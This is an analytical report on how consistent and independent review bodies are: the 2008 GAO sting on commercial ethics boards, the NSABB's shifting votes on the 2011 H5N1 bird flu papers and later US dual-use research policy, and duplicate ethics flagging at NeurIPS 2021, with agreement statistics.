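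The investigators had planted the faults, so the test came close to measuring whether the boards were right, not just whether they agreed. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, still insisted at the hearing that the gel was safe. He cited a toxicology report that found no sound scientific basis for calling its ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But Coast had requested the report only days before the hearing, about five months after approving the study, and nobody can establish that a litre of liquid is safe without knowing its main contents. The GAO did not check whether Fox and Argus were right about the medical dangers, but it didn't need to, since a board can refuse a study if the sponsor has not shown that the risks are reasonable.

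The investigators gave Coast one excuse by falsely telling it that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale. Kutz's answers at the hearing suggest that they told only Coast this, so the three boards may not have reviewed quite the same file. But a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. Coast's lead reviewer asked whether the claim was accurate, then told his colleagues that his recommendation would stand even if it was false.

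Fox and Argus noticed the bad science but not the fraud. None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence, although the licence dated from 1990 and Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years.

### What happened to Coast

Dueber called the test an illegal fraud on an innocent company. He said it had cost Coast more than $100,000 and that at least five employees would lose their jobs. He also argued that federal rules did not require a board to verify a doctor's licence or a device's clearance, though Coast had since begun to do so. After Coast learned that Congress was asking about the study, a team found out in only three or four hours that the company, the doctor and the clearance were all fake.

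The FDA then investigated and found several violations, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new participants join ongoing ones, and it later closed. The FDA had already warned Coast in March 2008 for letting someone with only a high school education carry out an expedited review.

The GAO also set up its own review board, which had no medical expertise and whose president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. The board advertised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired, and a sixth submitted a study involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround were the attraction. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, even though the forms mentioned a person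 named April Phuls and a town called Chetesville, Arizona. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. The department later added a warning to its website that registration does not show that a board is competent.

### How payment could sway a board

Coast approved the study without charging for the review, so a desire for the fee doesn't seem to explain its verdict. It had sent the investigators a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study", and it did not use the credit card number they supplied. Kutz told the hearing that the other two boards, which refused the study, did charge.

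A board that charges for refusals as well as approvals has little to gain from approving any one study, but approving studies can bring it future business. Dueber said that a study with hundreds of sites brings in far more than the single-study rate, so a board has good reason to keep a large sponsor happy. The chairman of the hearing said Coast's gross revenue for the previous year was $9.3 million, though another member said it was $4 million. The same incentive could affect outside evaluators of AI models if the developers pay them.

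Dueber replied that Coast's board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. This separation helps, but the company still sets the members' deadlines and usually chooses the members. Dueber had told congressional staff that the board typically decided on a study within 24 to 48 hours of receiving it. That speed was a selling point, but it gave members less time to read. A company that keeps fast, agreeable reviewers and drops slow, difficult ones could end up with a lenient board even if no reviewer thinks about money.

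Coast's records listed 356 studies over five years, all approved, with one dissent among 2,492 individual votes. If Coast had been refusing one study in a hundred, it would have had about a 3% chance of getting through 356 without a refusal. Dueber disputed the figures, saying that Coast had reviewed more studies than that and that later audits had overturned some approvals. The perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than the near-absence of dissent, because boards can demand changes instead of refusing a study. None of the boards that reviewed the European brain injury study refused it either.

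### Board shopping

Board shopping means taking a study to different boards until one approves it. Sponsors can do this one board at a time, or apply to several at once and use the most convenient answer. Kutz believed that if the gel company had been real, it could have ignored the refusals from Fox and Argus and relied on Coast's approval. Joanne Less of the FDA objected that a device this risky would also have needed the FDA's permission. That safeguard works if the sponsor is honest, but a dishonest sponsor could claim, as the investigators did, that the FDA had already cleared the device.

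A sponsor can get a dangerous study approved by applying to several boards, even if each board is fairly good. If each board had a 90% chance of rejecting the study, and their mistakes were unrelated, a sponsor willing to try five boards would have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of approval. A sponsor that knows which board is the most lenient may need only one application.

Nobody knows how often researchers shop for a lenient review board. In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions. It received 55 public comments and dropped the idea in January 2006, concluding that shopping either did not occur or was not common enough to justify a rule. According to Less, government inspectors knew of only a few cases. She added that sponsors often have innocent reasons for approaching several boards, such as starting a study sooner, and that sharing every review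 from a forty-site trial could overwhelm the system.

The FDA's evidence was weak because sponsors who shop among boards have no reason to say so, and without a disclosure rule the next board may never learn of a refusal. The workload objection is also weaker if sponsors have to report only refusals, which are much rarer than reviews. Coast used the FDA's decision in its marketing. In its coupon, it told customers that they were free to compare it with another board and promised to destroy their documents if they went elsewhere. Dueber, who had joined the company after it designed the coupon, told the hearing that shopping was a problem and that boards needed a shared database of submissions.

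### University boards have conflicts too

A university board does not depend on a sponsor's repeat business, but its members usually work for an institution that gains money and prestige from the research. They may also have their own ties to drug companies. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed members of academic boards in 2005 and asked almost the same questions in 2014. Times Higher Education reported that the first results, published in 2006, suggested some members were breaking federal conflict-of-interest rules.

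The second survey, *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015), found that nearly a third of members had ties to industry, a share that had not changed significantly since 2005, according to RheumNow's *IRB Conflicts of Interest Persist* (2015). Among members with a conflict, 20% did not always disclose it to the board, down from 45% in 2005. But 32% did not always leave the room when the board discussed the study in question, and 25% voted on it. Lincoln Daily News reported that voting by members with a conflict had not fallen significantly.

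The 25% is a share of the members with conflicts. Only about a third of all members had industry ties, so those who voted despite a conflict made up at most about 8% of the total. This figure relies on members admitting to something that federal rules forbid, so the true one may be higher. Some boards would also have had difficulty noticing such conflicts. Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* reports on a separate 2005 survey of board chairs at research-intensive medical institutions, in which a third of the boards did not require voting members to disclose industry ties.

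Employers can also pressure board members. The journal's press release, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015), reports that fewer members than in 2005 felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study, though some still did. Campbell's surveys covered only academic boards, so they can't show whether commercial boards handle conflicts better or worse.

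The federal rules on board members' conflicts of interest do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisation that runs them, but many boards do so voluntarily. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes practices at six commercial boards and five run by universities, hospitals or other institutions. Five of the six commercial boards barred people on the business side of the company from serving as reviewers, and four of the five institutional boards barred people who raise research money for the institution.

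### The growth of commercial review

According to the same GAO report, commercial boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards, which reviewed 42%. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of the rise by disrupting research at universities and hospitals, but the commercial share was growing well before 2020. The figures come from forms that researchers submit voluntarily.

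Commercial boards make up only about 2% of American boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the commercial reviews in 2021 and reviewed roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. Sponsors therefore have fewer large boards to shop among than when Coast was operating, but a bad practice at either company would now affect a great many studies.

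Sponsors have good reasons to use these boards. Two commercial boards told the GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards attached to institutions said it took about eighteen. Commercial boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Universities also spend some of the extra time improving a study's design or conducting separate scientific reviews, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. Commercial boards also have more experience with trials that run at many hospitals. One hospital said it might send later-stage trials to them and keep its own researchers' projects in-house.

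Federal agencies inspect few review boards. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations that run boards under its authority. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research that the health department funds or conducts, completed about seven a year, covering less than 1% of its boards. It first routinely inspected a commercial board in 2022, and found that the board had broken the rules. Both agencies choose whom to inspect partly by the number of studies a board reviews, but those numbers are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards had reported its combined total for each of them.

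### Are paid boards more lenient?

There is no good evidence either way. The closest comparison in the GAO report is that 7% of FDA inspections of commercial boards led to official action, the most serious outcome, compared with 4% of inspections overall. But the most common faults cited in the resulting FDA letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which don't show whether a board's decisions were sound. The FDA also considers past findings when choosing which boards to inspect, so the inspected boards are not a random sample.

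The rest of the evidence is mostly opinion. Most of the eleven experts the GAO consulted worried that private investors' interest in profit or speed might make boards less attentive to harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023) said that the private equity takeover had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. That may be true, but the GAO did not measure whether ownership affected verdicts. Neither federal agency had assessed how well boards of any kind protect participants. The GAO recommended that they look for a way to do so, and the health department agreed.

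The 2008 test can't show how commercial boards compare with university boards, because the GAO sent the gel to no university board. A university board might have refused it, or might have trusted a colleague's paperwork as Coast trusted a stranger's. All three boards charged for their reviews and two refused the gel, so payment alone does not guarantee approval. One approval out of three is also too little data to estimate how often commercial boards fail. Even if the GAO had picked the boards at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%. The GAO instead picked boards with light paperwork, which probably made an approval more likely.

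To compare commercial and university boards fairly, researchers would send the same applications, some with planted faults, to a random selection of both without telling the reviewers it was a test. The English exercises and the GAO's gel test each used part of this method. Researchers would also need to let the boards ask questions and reach final verdicts, because a board that sends a strict first letter can still approve the application later.

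## Two expert panels on the 2011 bird flu papers

Hospital and commercial ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and American boards are not supposed to consider how others might later use the results. When the results could be dangerous, governments have turned to other panels. In 2011 and 2012, two groups of experts considered whether journals should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The groups reached opposite conclusions, and one later changed its position.

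Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately studied how the H5N1 virus might become able to spread through the air between mammals. The virus rarely infects people, but 339 of the 576 human cases that the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded since 2003 were fatal. Supporters of publication hoped the findings would help health agencies spot dangerous strains early. Opponents feared that terrorists or careless laboratories would copy the work.

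The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Its members, who include scientists, lawyers, journal editors and public health experts, make non-binding recommendations on "dual-use" research, which could do both good and serious harm.

### Three verdicts in five months

The researchers submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, described the first review at a hearing in April 2012, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published as *Biological Security* (2012). In November 2011 the members unanimously opposed publishing the papers as they stood. They split over what to do instead, and the majority recommended publishing them without the details someone would need to repeat the work. Many accounts date this advice to December because it became public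 then.

The WHO held its own meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The participants agreed that research on the virus should continue, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), and favoured publishing both papers in full. Two Americans, Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. Fauci then directed the infectious disease institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

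The board met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions of the papers. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists the votes.

| Date | Panel | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | NSABB | Redact (split vote, after a unanimous vote against full publication) | The same |
| February 2012 | WHO meeting | Publish in full (Keim and Fauci disagreeing) | The same |
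| March 2012 | NSABB | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish after clarifications (12 to 6) |

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board voted unanimously both times on full publication of Kawaoka's paper, but in opposite ways, so every member who voted both times changed sides. On Fouchier's paper, the eighteen voters split twelve to six, which means that 81 of the 153 possible pairs of voters (53%) agreed. That is only slightly more than the 47% that would have agreed in a nine-to-nine split, even though the members had the same documents and briefings and two days to talk.

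### What changed between November and March

The authors had revised their papers and answered questions. Amy Patterson, the NIH official whose office ran the board, maintained that the members were judging new manuscripts, not reconsidering the old ones. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term. But the six dissenters read the same revised version of Fouchier's paper and called its data "immediately and directly enabling". They said they were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because of how he had designed his experiments, but that design had not changed since November. The revisions may have made the design clearer, but they can't fully explain why the board changed its position.

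The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought the findings could improve the monitoring of flu viruses and the choice of vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that the existing monitoring system was too weak to make much use of the findings soon, and that attention to laboratory results might distract from changes in the wild.

The members had more information in March, when they questioned the authors in person, heard from flu experts and received a classified security briefing. Keim told the senators that many members concluded that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have "undesirable political consequences". When the committee's chairman asked what he meant, Keim explained that some international agreements on flu were fragile and that intelligence officials expected secrecy to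 damage them. That is a reasonable concern, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the papers were, so a member could have changed their vote because of it while thinking the papers just as dangerous as before.

The government also released a new policy on dual-use research on 29 March, the first day of the meeting, and Keim listed it among the reasons for the board's shift. The policy covered proposed and ongoing research, so it couldn't make the two finished papers safer. At most, it could reassure members that someone would notice similar projects earlier in the future.

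The options had changed too. In November the board wanted to give the full details only to vetted experts, but no system for this existed, and officials concluded that they could not create one quickly, if at all. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports that officials had in effect removed redaction as an option before the March meeting, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. A member who liked redaction best, full publication second and no publication least would have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their mind. Some members probably did reason this way, since the board urged the government in the same March report to build a system of controlled access, and warned that findings unsuitable for wide release would probably emerge very soon.

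The panel's make-up explains the WHO's verdict better than it explains the board's reversal. The WHO invited people who were directly involved in the two studies or had knowledge of them, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012). Such a group understands the science well, but it is likely to include people who want the work published. Seton Hall University's commentary *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* raised the question of whether later discussions would include people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

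### Osterholm's complaint and the official reply

Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent Patterson a six-page letter, which someone leaked. He wrote that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He thought officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful analysis of risks and benefits.

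Osterholm's specific objections appear in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which his own centre publishes. He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect them. He also objected that nobody who monitored the virus on the front line spoke, although better monitoring was one of the main arguments for publication. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, and said it ignored the risk of irresponsible researchers repeating the work without proper precautions. Because Fouchier had told the meeting about a further finding that was not in his paper, Osterholm expected the board to face the same problem again soon. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board who had also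 voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter raised "very valid points".

Patterson answered on 25 April. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises her letter:

- She had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments on it from Osterholm.
- An official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented people who monitor and control the virus.
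- The board's own members were impartial experts, and they had discussed at length whether the papers would help someone misuse the research.
- Many members had told her that the security briefing was "thorough and helpful".
- Osterholm had himself presented some of the views that he said were missing.

The two letters contradict each other on one checkable fact. Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom officials did not invite, but Patterson said the NIH had received no such suggestions from him. Outsiders can't judge who was right about the briefing because its contents are classified.

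Patterson's reply is fairly strong on procedure, since six members voted against Fouchier's paper and so the meeting did not make dissent impossible. It is weaker on the conflict of interest, because an impartial board can still reach a slanted verdict if most of its technical evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. A dissenting member also shouldn't have to present the other side, because colleagues may discount his evidence as advocacy.

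### A funder that convenes the reviewers

The NIH had funded both studies. Its science policy office administered the board, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Official Discusses Reaction To Bird Flu Studies, Development Of Publishing Mechanism* (2012), and NIH staff chose the speakers for the March meeting. The board's recommendations then went to the NIH director and the health secretary (NIH, *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research*, 2012). In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins called the board independent. Its members did not work on either study, but the NIH controlled much of what they heard.

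The NIH had reason to want the papers published. If they had been judged too dangerous to print, more people would have asked why the NIH had paid for them, as senators already were. But the NIH would also have taken much of the blame if someone had misused the findings. The evidence that this conflict of interest influenced the verdict is mixed. The board opposed full publication in November under the same administrators, and Fauci, a senior official of the funding agency, still did not support it in February.

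The decision to seek a second review is harder to defend than the choice of speakers. Officials had a good reason for it, since the papers had changed. But a funder that likes the first verdict has no reason to seek another, so second reviews will tend to follow refusals. The funder then gets another chance of a mistaken approval, as a sponsor does by shopping among review boards. The funder's chance is smaller than the sponsor's, because the same reviewers will tend to repeat their earlier judgment.

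### Moving the review earlier

Almost everyone involved agreed that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. By then, several people know the results, and reviewers can only try to limit who reads them. The policy of March 2012 therefore required federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in research they were funding or considering. It covered certain dangerous pathogens and seven kinds of experiment that the board had identified.

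This moved the review earlier but left it with the funder. Fauci told the Senate committee that his institute had checked its own portfolio and classified ten of 381 outside grants and contracts as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. It classified none of the 404 projects by its own scientists that way. If the rate had been the same in both groups, about eleven of the 404 would have counted, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 50,000. The institute's scientists may do safer work, but the people counting were judging their colleagues, and no outside reviewer checked their count.

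Later policies moved some decisions further from the funder. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to identify risky work themselves. Guidance in 2017 called for the funder's parent department to review, before funding, research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. For NIH grants, that department was Health and Human Services, but the NIH still chose which proposals to refer to it. A 2024 policy merged these rules and kept a similar division, with funding agencies reviewing one category of research and a department-level panel also reviewing the more dangerous one.

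That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing it and halting "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The NIH ended funding for some foreign projects and suspended others, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects were paused, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

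### The 2026 policy

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research. It also creates one "independent third-party review body" for the whole government. If a project might fall under the ban, an agency can't fund it until this body confirms that the project is outside the ban. The body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year.

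This is more independent than the arrangement in 2012, when the agency that had funded the research ran the board. But the funding agencies jointly set up the new body, government officials sit on it, and the agency considering the grant still makes the final decision. The body also relies on researchers and their institutions for information. Researchers first declare whether their own project might be dangerous. If they say yes, a committee at their institution works with them on the risk-benefit assessment that the outside body reads. The committee can include the researchers' colleagues, as long as they have no conflicts of interest.

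If researchers say no, their project may never reach the outside body. The funding agency is supposed to look for cases they missed, and the body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative declarations each year. The White House science office may also check a sample of studies to see whether different agencies apply the policy consistently. Both checks are optional, and neither involves giving the same proposal to two sets of reviewers, the method that exposed disagreement among hospital committees in the English exercises.

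The ban will be hard to apply consistently because it depends on whether research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said in an article republished by 虎嗅网 that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to scare researchers away from all work on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, also objected. Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

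The policy mostly does not cover biology research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in the field. Most privately funded research also remains outside the rules, but institutions that receive federal money must report their potentially dangerous privately funded projects each year.

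Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. In September, the NIH said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had its own rules in place. The NIH still decides which of the projects it funds are too dangerous to continue, fifteen years after the journals received the two papers.

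## Duplicate ethics screening at the NeurIPS 2021 conference

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, has to screen thousands of papers in one summer and relies on volunteers to notice which ones raise ethical problems. In 2021, the organisers gave about a tenth of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers without telling the reviewers. They wanted to measure how much luck affects whether a paper is accepted, but the experiment also showed how often the two groups flagged the same papers for ethics review. Together, the groups flagged 42 papers, including three that both groups flagged.

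### How the ethics review worked

NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their broader impact statements or removed problematic datasets.

In 2021 the organisers extended ethics review to every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe how they ran it:

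1. Several technical reviewers read each paper, and an area chair managed their discussion. Any of them could flag the paper for ethics review and say what expertise it needed, such as privacy or discrimination.
2. An algorithm assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. The organisers had recruited 105, many from outside machine learning, and each had four or five papers on average.
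3. The ethics reviewers joined the paper's discussion, where the authors could reply to them. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).
4. Ethics reviewers only gave advice. If they raised a serious problem, the chairs of the ethics review and of the whole conference decided together what to do.

Technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 papers, or 2.9%. Common concerns included software that generates fake faces or voices, surveillance, poor treatment of crowdworkers, and datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. In many cases the ethics reviewers asked only for a fuller discussion of the problem. The chairs made acceptance of eight papers conditional on specific changes, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.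 In a separate track for datasets, which joined the process late, ten papers were flagged and one was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

Serious consequences were rarer than in the pilot, when 11 of the 13 papers faced rejection or conditions. About 42 flagged papers were accepted in 2021, so only about one in five of those that passed on technical grounds faced an ethical condition. The papers were different, so the chairs had not necessarily become more lenient.

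### Two committees and the same 882 papers

For the experiment, the conference's program chairs, who oversee the selection of papers, chose 10% of papers at random, assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each, and split those reviewers at random between the original and a copy (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each version had its own area chair and senior area chair. The reviewers did not know that a second version existed. The papers' authors found out just before the first reviews appeared, when 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

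This test was less open to bias than most of the hospital comparisons because the committees could not copy each other and had no reason to act differently while being measured. The first committee flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, with three in common.

| | Second committee flags | Second committee does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flags | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee does not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
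| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The two committees agreed on 843 papers, or 96%: both flagged 3 and neither flagged 840. But each committee flagged only about one paper in forty, so they would have agreed on 95% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11. This kappa is our calculation from the flag and overlap counts that the organisers published.

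If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have shared about 23 × 22 / 882 = 0.57 flagged papers on average. They shared three, about five times as many, and random flagging would produce three or more only about 2% of the time. So the reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but only weakly. The exact kappa depends heavily on a few shared flags. It would have been 0.02 with one shared flag and 0.20 with five.

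When one committee flagged a paper for ethics review, the other agreed about 13% of the time, and when one didn't flag a paper, the other agreed 98% of the time. If every paper either needed an ethics review or didn't, the two committees made at least 39 mistakes between them.

One reason for the disagreement is that a flag usually came from one person: 97% of the flagged papers at the conference were flagged by a single reviewer, and only eight by more than one. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at another conference, ICLR, where flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. In most of the 25 cases they read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

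The wording of the review form probably added to the disagreement. Reviewers had to answer yes or no to "Should this paper be sent for ethics review?" Two reviewers with the same concern could answer differently if one wanted an expert's opinion and the other thought the problem was obvious or that the authors had already dealt with it.

### Comparison with acceptance decisions

The same committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. This is close to the kappa of 0.29 for three English hospital ethics committees and about three times the kappa for ethics flags. Even at this level of agreement, about half the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its selection again.

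Ethics may not be the main reason for the committees' low agreement on flags. They also agreed little on which papers to choose for talks or "spotlights", which are about as rare as ethics flags. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with three in common, for a kappa of about 0.08. Picking a few papers out of hundreds seems to produce low agreement whatever the reviewers are looking for.

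Acceptance decisions also get more attention than ethics flags. Several reviewers score the paper and discuss it, and senior chairs compare decisions across the conference, whereas one person can flag a paper by ticking a box. When the organisers later asked chairs about papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Nobody seems to have asked the same about the 39 disputed flags. The answers would have been useful, because a borderline case of missing documentation matters much less than a missed surveillance system.

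### Pairs of ethics reviewers

Ethics reviewers then judged whether each flagged paper had a real problem. They agreed with each other more often than the technical reviewers had, but the comparison is not fair.

Bengio and colleagues report that at least one reviewer ticked "no ethical issue" for 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews. In 42% of those cases, the other reviewer disagreed. The two reviewers were therefore split on 0.61 × 0.42 ≈ 26% of papers and agreed on the other 74%. Since 202 papers had two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed on about 52 papers and agreed on about 150.

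| Judgment of the two ethics reviewers | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% | 79 |
| One saw an issue | 26% | 52 |
| Neither saw an issue | 35% | 71 |

On average, a reviewer saw an issue in 52% of papers, so two reviewers would agree by chance about 50% of the time. The observed agreement was 74%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.49 using unrounded figures. The organisers did not publish the agreement rate or kappa, but both can be calculated from their percentages, assuming that a reviewer who left the box empty saw an issue.

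These figures cover only papers that someone had already flagged, so they don't measure how often two ethics reviewers would agree about the other 97% of submissions, where problems are presumably rarer and less obvious. Both reviewers also knew that a colleague had flagged the paper, which may have made them more likely to give the same answer. The figures therefore don't show that ethics specialists are four times as consistent as technical reviewers.

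The ethics reviewers agreed less about whether the authors had acknowledged the problem. For 82% of papers, at least one reviewer ticked a box to say that they had not. The other reviewer disagreed in 43% of those cases, or 35% of all papers. Some of this disagreement may be due to confusion about the form. Neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of papers, but only 18% of papers drew no complaint about an unacknowledged issue. So in at least 17% of papers, a reviewer must have faulted the authors for failing to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer thought existed.

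### False alarms and missed papers

The ethics reviewers judged about a third of the papers with two ethics reviews to be false positives, meaning that reviewers had flagged them although they had no ethical problem. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them, for example for presenting results badly. Others had flagged plagiarism, which the organisers had mistakenly listed as an ethical issue.

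Flagged papers also did worse than others. Their authors withdrew 29% of them, compared with 20% of all submissions, and the conference accepted 16%, compared with 25.6% overall. A flag may hurt a paper's chances, or reviewers may tend to flag papers they already think are weak, which would make the flag partly a measure of technical quality.

False negatives, papers with a real problem that nobody flags, are harder to count. The organisers found some late in the process by searching the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and the generation of faces or voices. This kind of search is consistent because it treats every paper alike, but it misses problems that nobody thought to list and harmful applications described in unusual words.

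The duplicated papers allow a rough estimate of how many cases the reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The two committees flagged 23 and 22 papers, with three in common, so the same method gives 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers that some committee might flag. Many of those would be false alarms. If a third of each committee's flags were false and all three shared flags were genuine, the estimate would fall to about 15 × 15 / 3 = 75 papers with a real problem, and each committee would have found about one in five of them.

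With only three shared papers, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The method also assumes that all problems are equally easy to notice. If some are easier to notice than others, both committees will tend to find those, and the true number of missed papers will be higher than the estimate.

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 researchers about ethics review at computer security conferences, and one suggested that ethics committees should also read a random sample of papers. At NeurIPS 2021, sending 100 unflagged papers to two ethics reviewers each would have added 200 reviews, or about two per reviewer. That would have been a substantial burden for volunteers, but it would have given the organisers their first direct measure of how much the flags miss.

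### What changed in 2022 and 2023

The 2022 organisers made consistency their main objective. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that they introduced a provisional code of ethics and a list of withdrawn datasets, and began passing plagiarism cases to the program chairs. They again searched for sensitive topics to find papers that reviewers had missed.

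The ethics chairs made less progress on getting written reasons for flags. Technical reviewers could still flag a paper without explaining why, and 115 of the 419 flags in the main track did not even name a category. The chairs had to check all 115 papers by hand, and found no apparent issue in 103. They relayed a suggestion to make reviewers fill in a comment box, but there was no such box that year. The chairs did write justifications for the most serious cases, four papers in the datasets track for which they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance.

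In 2023 the conference adopted a full Code of Ethics, and main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.77%), down from 4.37% the year before. The ethics chairs saw this trend, along with a sharp fall in the datasets track, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

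The numbers are a shaky basis for that conclusion. The two years' chairs give different totals for 2022, and neither post explains the difference.

| Flagged papers in 2022 | Main track | Datasets track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the 2022 chairs | 419 | 81 | 500 |
| According to the 2023 chairs | 362 | 112 | 474 |

The flag rate in the datasets track fell from 25% to 11% on the later count, but only from 18% to 11% on the earlier one. The new form may also explain the lower flag rate in the main track. According to the 2023 chairs, 80 of the main-track flags in 2022 named no area. Without those, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. Some reviewers who would once have left the area blank probably picked one, so the rise doesn't prove that problems became more common.

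Neither post reports how often reviewers agreed. The changes look sensible, and asking people to name a concern probably reduces careless flags, but NeurIPS has not shown that two committees would now flag the same papers.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the main track had 21,575 submissions, more than twice as many as in 2021. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) discusses noise in acceptance decisions at length but gives no figures on ethics review.

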